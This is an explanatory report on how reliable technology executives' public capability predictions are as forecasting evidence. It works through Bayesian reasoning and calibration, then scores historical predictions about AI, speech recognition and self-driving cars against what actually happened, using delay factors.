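# How reliable are technology executives' public capability predictions as forecasting evidence?

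## What makes an executive's prediction evidence at all?

Technology executives regularly predict in public when a car will drive itself without supervision, when a fusion plant will supply electricity, or when software will match a human expert. Investors, governments and researchers plan around such predictions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) noted in a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly software that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) one to four years away. If those leaders are right, much of the preparation the review recommends would have to happen far faster or would come too late.

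"Executive" here means a founder, chief executive or head of a research programme who directs the work and speaks for it in public. The term includes a professor who runs a state-funded laboratory, but not an analyst, investor or journalist who comments from outside.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses the view of Tyler Burge and Richard Foley that a speaker's assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, even when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker's reliability. Goldman doesn't reject this principle but shows its limits. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You may reasonably believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The principle also doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can accept both claims.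 So when two executives predict different years for the same machine, their audience has to ask how each prediction depends on the facts.

### Predictions, dates, targets and visions

A capability prediction is a public claim that a technology will be able to do a stated thing, usually by a stated date. Executives make several other kinds of statements that sound similar. The examples below come from a fictional company that builds a laundry-folding robot.

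| Kind of statement | Invented example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability prediction | "By the end of 2028 our robot will fold a mixed basket of washing as fast as an adult." | The robot cannot do it by then |
| Deployment prediction | "By 2030 one household in ten will own a folding robot." | The robot works, but few people buy it |
| Product date | "The robot goes on sale in March 2028." | The company postpones the launch, whatever the robot can do |
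| Internal target | "The team is aiming for twenty shirts an hour by June." | The team misses a goal that its manager may never have expected it to reach |
| Vision statement | "Our grandchildren will never fold a shirt." | Nothing could show it false within a useful time |

Deployment predictions, which are about how widely people will buy or use a technology, cause the most confusion. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in ordinary products and when it measurably affects the economy. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first factories to adopt electricity by two to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major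 effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers, also reported in the RAND review, suggests how much the distinction can matter. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is presumably a real delay between having a machine and using it everywhere. Some of it may come from how the questions were worded, and the review lists the result among the framing effects that affect expert surveys.

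Targets should also be treated separately, for a different reason. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, describes a forecast as the most accurate prediction that the available information allows, a goal as what one would like to happen, and a plan as the actions meant to bring the two together. It adds that businesses often confuse them. A manager can sensibly set a date that the team has one chance in five of meeting, if the date makes people work faster. But when the manager repeats that date in public, the audience may mistake it for a forecast.

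Executives also partly control what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip and became a schedule for the whole semiconductor industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An executive who predicts a capability by 2028 and then moves half the engineers onto the project makes that date more likely, so a public target can be some evidence of effort even when it is a poor forecast.

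### The terms for checking a prediction

A resolution criterion is the test, fixed in advance, that decides whether a prediction came true. For the folding robot, it would specify which garments go into the basket, who the adult is and how many dropped socks are allowed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) suggests that the poor record of early AI forecasts may be partly due to vague targets, and gives a chess forecast as a counterexample. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone can check who won a chess match, but there is no comparable measure of "machine intelligence", the target most forecasters had chosen.

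Forecasting platforms that ask the public when AGI will arrive have to write a concrete test for it, but such a test is usually narrower than the idea of AGI and easier to satisfy. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. An executive who picks the test after making a prediction can likewise choose one that is easy to pass.

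A prediction's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it names. If an executive says in January 2026 that a robot will work by January 2028, the horizon is two years. The delay factor is the actual time divided by the predicted time, so if the robot first works in January 2031, after five years, the factor is 2.5. A factor below one means the capability came early. Until the capability arrives, the factor has only a lower bound, and averaging only finished projects makes delays look shorter than they are.

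A base rate is how often similar predictions have come true or similar projects have finished on time, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. The choice of class can matter more than anything the speaker says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example using death rates. Of roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died that year, a rate of 0.9%. Among the 16.6 million aged 75 or over, the rate was 8.2%. Both are correct base rates for the same eighty-year-old, but the second is about nine times the first. For the folding robot, the reference class could be every dated promise by a robotics company, or only the promises of companies that already had a working prototype. Reasonable people will disagree about which class is better.

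Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking calibration requires many resolved predictions with stated probabilities. An executive who says "by 2028" without giving a probability sounds nearly certain but offers little else to check.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

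Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind on hearing a statement. The version in odds is the easiest to use. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the speaker making the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the speaker making it if the claim is false. People tend to forget the second probability.

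Suppose a listener thinks the folding robot has a 10% chance of working within two years, and the chief executive then says it will. Suppose also that the chief executive would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and, because optimism is good for business, 0.8 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying the listener's original odds of 1 to 9 by 1.125 gives odds of 1 to 8, so the announcement raises the listener's estimate from 10% to about 11%.

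The same calculation may be easier to believe in whole numbers. Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 will have the machine working within two years, and 90 of their chief executives say so. The other 900 will not, but 720 of their chief executives say they will. Of the 810 who predict success, 90 are right, or one in nine.

Suppose the same listener hears a more careful speaker, one who says "within two years" with probability 0.9 if it is true and only 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become even and the probability rises from 10% to 50%. The same words are stronger evidence from this speaker, who would have been less likely to say them about a robot that was not going to work.

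The rule also implies that a habitual optimist's silence is stronger evidence than an announcement. If the chief executive who nearly always says "within two years" declines to say it, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.2, or one half, and the listener should lower their estimate from 10% to about 5%.

Even a careful speaker's prediction can leave an unlikely claim unlikely. If the listener starts at 1%, that speaker's ratio of 9 raises the probability only to about 8%. People who overlook this commit what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the base-rate fallacy, confusing how much a piece of evidence adds with how much evidence there is in total. The entry also explains why the likelihood ratio is worth isolating. A sceptic who starts at 1% and an enthusiast who starts at 50% will finish far apart, but they can agree on the ratio and trace their disagreement to their starting odds. That agreement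 is harder to reach for executives than for a medical test, where a laboratory can count the true and false positives. The listener has to estimate the 0.9 and the 0.8 from the speaker's record, or from the records of similar speakers, and the estimates will be rough.

Several executives saying the same thing may add less evidence than it seems. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if the expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a rival chief executive would match a competitor's date for a robot 80% of the time whether or not the robot is going to work, the extra likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the second announcement adds no evidence. This holds even if the rival doesn't follow blindly, as long as the copying is unrelated to the truth of the claim. The rival's agreement does count if the rival ran separate tests, or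 listened to the competitor's reasons and looked seriously for flaws in them.

### Accuracy and informativeness

Scoring executives by how often they are right can be badly misleading. Suppose three machines first work in 2012, 2019 and 2031. One executive predicted 2010, 2017 and 2029. Every forecast was wrong, but each was exactly two years early, so anyone who adds two years to this executive's next forecast will have the correct date. Another executive says every year that each machine is "two years from now", until it arrives. This executive is right three times, in 2010, 2017 and 2029, but would have said the same thing whether or not a machine was two years away. The likelihood ratio of the prediction is therefore exactly 1, and by Bayes' rule it should not change anyone's estimate of when a machine will arrive.

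Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, gives this difference a precise form. Pohle splits the average error of a set of forecasts into three parts:

average error = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is how much the outcomes vary. Resolution, or information content, is how much of that variation the forecasts let a listener anticipate (it is unrelated to a resolution criterion). Miscalibration is the part of the error that comes from systematic mistakes. If error is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, and arrival dates have a standard deviation of five years, uncertainty is 25. An executive whose predicted dates are always two years too early has a resolution of 25 and a miscalibration of 2² = 4, for an average error of 25 − 25 + 4 = 4. A cautious person who always names the average date makes no systematic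 mistake but has an average error of 25.

Pohle's own example is more extreme. The quantity to forecast is the sum of a knowable part and pure noise, each with a variance of 1. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average has zero miscalibration and an error of 2. A "sign-reversed" forecaster knows the knowable part exactly but reports it with the wrong sign, which gives a much larger error of 5. A listener who has noticed the habit can flip the sign and reduce the error to 1, the lowest possible without foreseeing the noise.

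Calibration alone is therefore a weak reason to trust a forecaster. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) cites a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster needs to know almost nothing about the outcome to be calibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) shows that miscalibrated predictors can't be ranked by their usefulness to a decision-maker from their forecasts alone, because the measure must also include what tends to happen after each forecast. Assessing executives therefore requires a record of outcomes as well as a list of their bold statements.

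Real executives are less consistent than one who is always two years early. Pohle warns that correcting a forecaster requires knowing their systematic mistake, which few people observe for long enough to learn, and that the mistake can change when the world does. An executive who was two years early about dictation software might be ten years early about robots. Most insiders' judgments also contain noise, which adding a fixed number of years does not remove. In Pohle's example, a forecaster sees the knowable part of an outcome through noise with half the variance of the signal. The best forecast then gives two thirds of the weight to the noisy reading and one third to the long-run average. The more noise there is, the more weight the average should get. For a technology date, the base rate serves as that average.

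### Incentives, private information and selection

Interpreting executives' predictions would be routine if listeners knew how those statements depend on the facts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, credits AI company leaders with the best view of the next generation of systems, but discounts their forecasts for incentives to hype, selection bias and a lack of forecasting expertise. Much the same may be true of founders in other industries.

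An executive's prediction can be evidence because the executive has seen prototypes, test results and budgets that outsiders have not, so a listener who ignores it may be throwing away the best evidence there is. But an early date can attract money, staff and attention, so an executive may announce it almost as readily when it is false as when it is true. The predictions that reach the public are also not a fair sample of what insiders believe, because people who expect a technology soon are more likely to found companies to build it, and newspapers are more likely to repeat a bold date than a cautious one. This selection bias is harder to spot in any single statement than the executive's incentives are.

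## How did the early predictions about AI and speech recognition turn out?

The founders of artificial intelligence research ran laboratories, raised money and talked to newspapers, so they count as executives here. They also gave dates for their predictions, most of which passed long ago. The best-known predictions come from a lecture that Herbert Simon gave in 1957. He wrote it with Allen Newell, his research partner at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, and they published it in 1958.

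### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Simon told an audience of operations researchers that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and he made four predictions for the next ten years. His evidence was a handful of programs, which he described in passages reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One proved mathematical theorems, another could tell an A from an O, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew the rudiments of chess. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few".

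| Prediction, for about 1968 | What happened | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|
| A computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 | 3.9 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that a person had posed in the 1930s | At least 3.8 |
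| A computer will compose music in which critics find "considerable aesthetic value" | Simon and Newell named no critics and no test | Cannot be calculated |
| "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | Computer models became influential, but most theories did not take this form | No arrival date |

Only the chess prediction had a resolution criterion that anyone could apply. Even there, Sullivan (1997) pointed out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that Deep Blue won a private match, not the official title. The date the theorem prediction came true depends on what "discover" means. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture but did not formulate it, so a reader who requires both has to choose a later date. The music prediction was arguably true when Simon made it, since he mentioned that a computer at the University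 of Illinois was already composing and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting. The psychology prediction depended on what psychologists would choose to do, which makes it closer to a prediction about deployment than about capability.

Later forecasts about chess came closer. In 1968 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, told the Scottish champion David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the resulting bet and first lost a match to a computer in 1989, which gives a delay factor of 2.1 for an easier target than the world champion. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, reports that the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. It happened in 1997. By 1990 chess programs had decades of published ratings, the same kind of record that Russell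 and Norvig extended to reach 1997 and that Simon and Newell had lacked.

Some outside experts instead underestimated AI. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admitted that he had expected Kasparov to win quite easily.

It is less clear whether Deep Blue won at chess by the method that Simon and Newell had in mind. They planned to find out how people solve ill-defined problems and to put those rules of thumb into computers. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, whereas a human player almost certainly considers no more than about a thousand lines before a move. Simon and his co-author Toshinori Munakata nevertheless denied that speed explained the 1997 victory. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and its speed only doubled before the rematch. With four or five continuations to examine at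 each turn, doubling the speed adds less than half a turn of look-ahead (log 2 / log 4.5 ≈ 0.46). Since grandmasters saw a qualitative change in its play, Simon and Munakata credited better chess knowledge. This is a good argument about what changed between 1996 and 1997, but it doesn't show that a slow machine with the same knowledge would have won.

Simon never disowned the predictions. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia note, he acknowledged being off by a factor of four on chess. The philosopher William Rapaport asked him for a citation the year after Deep Blue's win, in an exchange published as Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. Simon replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons, adding, "Some people never seem to learn."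 His verdict is defensible if the predictions are judged on whether machines would ever do these things, which many people in 1957 doubted, but they were a poor forecast for anyone who had planned around the 1968 date.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. It is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 by the usual date, and machines were nowhere near that ability in either year. Household robots that could fold laundry or wash dishes were still largely experimental in the mid-2020s, so the delay factor, counting from 1960, is at least 66 / 20, or 3.3, and still rising.

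Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction by quoting it without the next sentence, in which Simon wrote that humans would keep their comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI.

The context seems to soften Simon's claim less than that. Comparative advantage is the economists' reason for leaving a task to a worker who is worse at it when the better worker is more valuable elsewhere, and it applies even if machines can do everything. Simon made separate predictions about capability and employment, which he distinguished with the words "technologically" and "economically". The capability prediction failed, but the employment prediction has held up much better, since rough manual work and personal service did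 stay largely human for the twenty years he was describing.

### A quotation that Minsky denied

Marvin Minsky, who helped to found MIT's AI laboratory, appears in most collections of failed predictions because of a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. That puts the deadline between 1973 and 1978, but no machine yet does everything on the list. Taken at face value, the prediction would have a delay factor of at least 7, which is the 56 years since the article divided by the longest predicted wait of 8 years.

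There are good reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the Stanford robot that the article described, said that Darrach had reported demonstrations that never took place. Muehlhauser also found errors in the article that don't depend on anyone's testimony. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the machine could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

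Minsky's denial is well supported, but there is less support for his account of what he believed instead. He remembered holding a much vaguer view at the time, a joke of McCarthy's that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it dates from 1981. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought the timetable wishful and asked for fifteen years, though his other errors make that report weak evidence too.

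Minsky made a bold prediction under his own name in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 years, the deadline was 1992, and the field missed it badly. Whether the systems of 2026 meet that description is debatable, but even a generous judge would put the date in the 2020s, which gives a delay factor above 2. The *Life* quotation implies a much larger error, but Minsky should be judged on the prediction he published himself.

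### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters an early demonstration of the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In the demonstration, an ordinary IBM computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* called the perceptron the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to Visionary Marketing (2024), the article reported that the first machine would be ready in about a year and cost $100,000.

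Rosenblatt later blamed the press. Rosenblatt (1962) compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but conceded that his preliminary reports had lacked mathematical rigour. At least some of the claims were his own, though. For example, Popular Science's *From the archives* quotes him claiming in 1958 that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were "conscious of their existence". He gave no date for that, so nobody can calculate a delay factor.

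In his own article from that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that a machine would soon be able to recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The results he reported were narrower. After training on 100 squares and 100 circles, a small perceptron should classify a figure it had seen before correctly with probability 0.92 and a new one with probability 0.85. Rosenblatt also admitted that the early design could not form useful categories unaided, because it drifted towards giving the same answer to everything.

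Rosenblatt demonstrated a purpose-built machine in 1960, after about twice as long as the article had promised. It classified simple images but did not read or write in any ordinary sense. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of this type had severe limits, and funding for such research soon almost disappeared. But multi-layered descendants of the perceptron were reading handwritten postcodes by 1989, 31 years after the Navy's announcement. Rosenblatt had also written that "very slight modifications" should let a perceptron recognise speech. Networks of this family eventually did so, but only after more than fifty years and much larger changes.

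### Were the experts any better than laypeople?

Famous failures are a biased sample, because people quote predictions that make a good story. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to avoid this bias by using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had gathered by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year by rules such as taking the midpoint of a range, so a forecast of 2020 to 2040 became 2030.

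The predicted dates varied widely, and experts commonly differed by fifty years. Many predictions still clustered around the same distance into the future. Of the 62 that the study classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) classed as non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of laypeople, and that both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. They rejected the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the speaker's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected date of death.

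The comparison between experts and laypeople rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the public spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecast was reached, and 62 entries there were labelled "expert authority", which roughly meant an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. The study seems to have treated these entries as a list of experts, and its authors agreed that there had been an error. As a result, Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was also labelled "expert authority".

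Armstrong then recounted the predictions by profession. Researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, against 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleaned the data and cut it to 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers, though the groups contained only 13 and 16 predictions, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, the people most committed to building AI expected it soonest, and surveys of researchers tend to give later dates than public statements do.

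AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If AI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, 21 of the ten-year predictions have failed, but only 11 of the twenty-year predictions and one of the thirty-year predictions. Most of the failures are short forecasts, even though forecasting habits stayed the same. If failed predictions look just like predictions as a whole, as Armstrong and Sotala found, forecasting habits have probably changed over time.

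There is some direct evidence that early predictions had shorter horizons. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned dataset were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. However, predictions from before and after 2000 have similar horizons. Muehlhauser also urges caution because about 70% of the cleaned collection came from early AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists and a single series of interviews.

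The tendency to name a date about twenty years off does hold up. The mathematician I. J. Good, an early theorist of machine intelligence, is one example. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date sixteen years later, to 1994, give or take ten years.

A forecaster can rationally keep pushing back a predicted date. If they think AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, the date by which they give it a 50% chance of having arrived will always be about twenty years away. But a listener learns nothing new when such a forecast is repeated, as with the executive whose machine is always "two years from now".

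### Pierce and the case against speech recognition

John Pierce, the executive who ran research at Bell Laboratories, published a letter in 1969 arguing, in effect, that speech recognition was going nowhere. The state of the art gave him some support. Two years earlier, Science News had reported on an IBM device that recognised the words "one" to "nine".

Pierce argued that people guess most of what others say from what they know, rather than really hearing it, and that this is why a native speaker can follow a conversation on a noisy train when a fluent foreigner cannot. He inferred that a machine could not transcribe general speech unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and command of language. Special-purpose recognisers might work, in his view, but would have very limited use. He thought the field was deceiving its funders and had produced no solid knowledge.

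*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese retrospective with the same title as Pierce's letter, reports that the letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech recognition research. A visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted the work several years later. An executive's pessimism can therefore delay a technology, just as a public target can speed one up.

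Pierce gave no date, so his forecast has no delay factor. He was right that general recognition was not close, but too pessimistic about limited uses. *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), from Bell Laboratories itself, reported that recognisers had been useful in well-designed applications since the late 1970s and that commercial machines could recognise digits spoken by strangers over the telephone. His claim about intelligence was wrong as stated, because systems with no general understanding later transcribed ordinary conversation. It still contained an important truth, because those systems relied heavily on statistics about which words tend to follow which, a crude substitute for the knowledge Pierce said a listener needs.

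### Word error rates, from 43% to 5%

Speech researchers had something that AI researchers lacked, an agreed score. In 1989 Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues, in *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems*, named the word error rate as the measure of a recogniser. It compares the machine's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

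A system that gets one word wrong and drops another in a twenty-word sentence has a word error rate of 10%. Extra words also count as errors, so a very bad transcript can have a rate above 100%.

Experts with the same figures still disagreed about how speech recognition would progress. In the mid-1990s, two conference papers argued that recognisers had only about ten times the error rate of people, and that steady improvement would close the gap. Stephen Levinson of Bell Laboratories replied in *Speech Recognition Technology* that the field needed a revolution in its thinking, more basic research and less premature selling. In *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, Price (1998) found that machines were still significantly worse than people and easily disrupted by noise, but good enough for many useful applications.

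On recorded telephone conversations, the usual difficult test for speech recognition, an IBM system got 43% of words wrong in 1995. By 2004 IBM had reduced this to 15.2%. Progress then slowed for the rest of the decade, and some observers concluded that recognition had reached its limit. In 2011 Microsoft researchers replaced part of the standard statistical model with a deep neural network, a many-layered descendant of the perceptron, and cut errors on one set of telephone calls by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The rival camps of the 1990s could each claim to be partly right, since errors fell by nearly a factor of ten between 1995 and 2017, but the last part of the fall came from a change of method.

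In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity. It got 5.9% of words wrong on a set of phone conversations known as Switchboard, the same as the professional transcribers Microsoft had tested. IBM then measured human transcribers more carefully and found that they could achieve an error rate of 5.1%. Microsoft's system matched that rate in August 2017.

These results covered a narrower range of speech than "parity" suggests. In the Switchboard calls, strangers discuss an assigned topic. On a second set of calls, between friends and relatives, IBM's human transcribers got 6.8% of words wrong, compared with nearly 10% for Microsoft's 2017 system. Systems have continued to make more errors on harder speech. In mid-2025, the leading model on a public ranking of English recognisers got under 2% of words wrong in audiobooks but about 10% in recorded meetings.

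### Speech was also supposed to replace the keyboard

In 1997 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted that within ten years speech recognition would be good enough to be a standard part of how people used computers. Microsoft did build dictation into the version of Windows it released in 2007, but at a public demonstration the year before, the software had turned "Dear mom" into "Dear aunt" and failed to correct the error. A fairer date for success is probably 2011, when Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone. By that date the prediction took 14 years instead of ten, a delay factor of 1.4, which is good by the standards of early AI predictions.

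Gates's forecast about people's habits did worse. In 2008 he told students at Carnegie Mellon University that within five years people would make more internet searches by speaking than by typing. In 2016, three years after that deadline, Google said that about 20% of searches in its American mobile app and on Android phones were spoken, and voice should do best on those devices.

Kurzweil went further, predicting in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by continuous speech recognition. He had founded a speech recognition company, so he knew the technology firsthand. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, which attributes the forecast to one of his later books, concludes that dictation did not become a mainstream way of producing text. Poor accuracy may still have been the main obstacle in 2009, but that explanation became much weaker after 2017, when machines could transcribe many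 conversations about as well as professionals and most office workers kept typing. Speaking is usually faster than typing, but colleagues can overhear it, and changing a sentence by voice is awkward.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most widely repeated forecast. In 2014 he said that within five years at least half of all searches would use speech or images. For years marketers misquoted this as a prediction that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020, leaving out images and changing the date. Ng's original forecast also failed by a wide margin. In late 2024, five years after his deadline, Google reported nearly 20 billion image searches a month, or about 240 billion a year, out of more than 5 trillion searches of all kinds. Image searches were therefore roughly 5% of the total, and spoken searches would have had to make up another 45%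 for the forecast to be correct.

Ng was right about the technology, as speech recognition improved at least as fast as he could have hoped. His prediction was useful evidence about accuracy, but a listener who had redesigned a business around spoken search would not have done well. Gates gave his version of the prediction five years. Eighteen years later, no major search company has reported that people speak more searches than they type, so the delay factor is at least 3.6 and still growing.

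## What did car and technology executives say about self-driving cars, and what happened?

Carmakers have never agreed on a single test for self-driving cars comparable to the error rate speech researchers used. The closest is a scale of automation levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the person can look away but must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, such as inside one city, while a Level 5 car would do so everywhere. Level 5 cars do not yet exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers. When an executive promises "full autonomy" without naming a level, it is unclear what would fulfill the prediction.

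### Seven predictions from 2012 to 2017

In the table, "at least" marks a claim that had not come true by December 2026.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | What happened | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | "You can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people experience it | 2017 | Google's project, now called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
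| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, August 2013 | "I am committing to be ready to introduce" self-driving technology by 2020 | End of 2020 | Nissan sold hands-off motorway assistance from 2019, but a driver must supervise it | At least 1.8 |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | Late 2019 | The Phoenix service opened in 2020, but most American teenagers still need a licence to get around by car | 1.2 in Phoenix, at least 2.6 for the country |
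| Wang Jing, Baidu, December 2015 | Self-driving vehicles in public use within three years | End of 2018 | Baidu's partner had built 100 slow minibuses for parks and similar sites by July 2018. Paid driverless taxis followed in two Chinese cities in August 2022 | 0.9 for minibuses, 2.2 for taxis |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume car for ride-hailing with "no steering wheel" | End of 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 | At least 1.9 |
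| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | September 2021 | People still drive most Lyft passengers | At least 2.0 |
| Dan Ammann, General Motors, November 2017 | Ready to deploy "in large scale, in the most complex environments" | End of 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022, and GM stopped funding them in December 2024 | 2.2 for a small service, at least 4.3 at large scale |

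These predictions are famous, so they are not a fair sample. Still, most of the factors are close to two, which is better than Simon and Newell's. Several also depend on how generously one reads the predictions. Brin said only that people would "experience" the technology, and members of the public began riding in Waymo's Phoenix cars in April 2017, within his five years, though with an employee behind the wheel. Urmson's remark was a target, and partly a joke, so scoring it as a forecast is a little unfair.

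Ford came closer to the predicted capability than the table suggests. In May 2022, five months after the deadline, Argo ran Ford cars with nobody at the wheel in parts of Miami and Austin, carrying its own employees. But Fields had also predicted a business built on the cars, and that was much further away. Ford gave up that October because, as its new chief executive Jim Farley put it, profitable self-driving cars at scale were "a long way off".

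### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has made more self-driving predictions with specific dates than anyone else. The horizons below are in years, and "at least" again marks claims that were still unfulfilled in December 2026.

| When | Musk's claim | Deadline | Horizon | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | "90 per cent of miles driven within three years" | September 2016 | 3.0 | No agreed test |
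| September 2014 | A driver could sleep through the journey in five or six years | 2020 | 5.5 | At least 2.2 |
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | 2.0 | At least 5.5 |
| January 2016 | Owners could summon their car from across the country | January 2018 | 2.0 | At least 5.4 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | 1.2 | 7.7 on a generous reading |
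| April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | 1.7 | At least 4.5 |
| July 2020 | The "basic functionality" of Level 5 | End of 2020 | 0.5 | At least 13 |
| January 2021 | The car would drive itself more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | 0.9 | At least 6.3 |
| January 2022 | "shocked if we do not achieve full self-driving safer than a human" | End of 2022 | 0.9 | At least 5.2 |
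| July 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | End of 2023 | 0.5 | At least 7.5 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in Texas and California | End of 2025 | 1.2 | At least 1.8 |
| July 2025 | Self-driving taxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | 0.4 | At least 3.1 |
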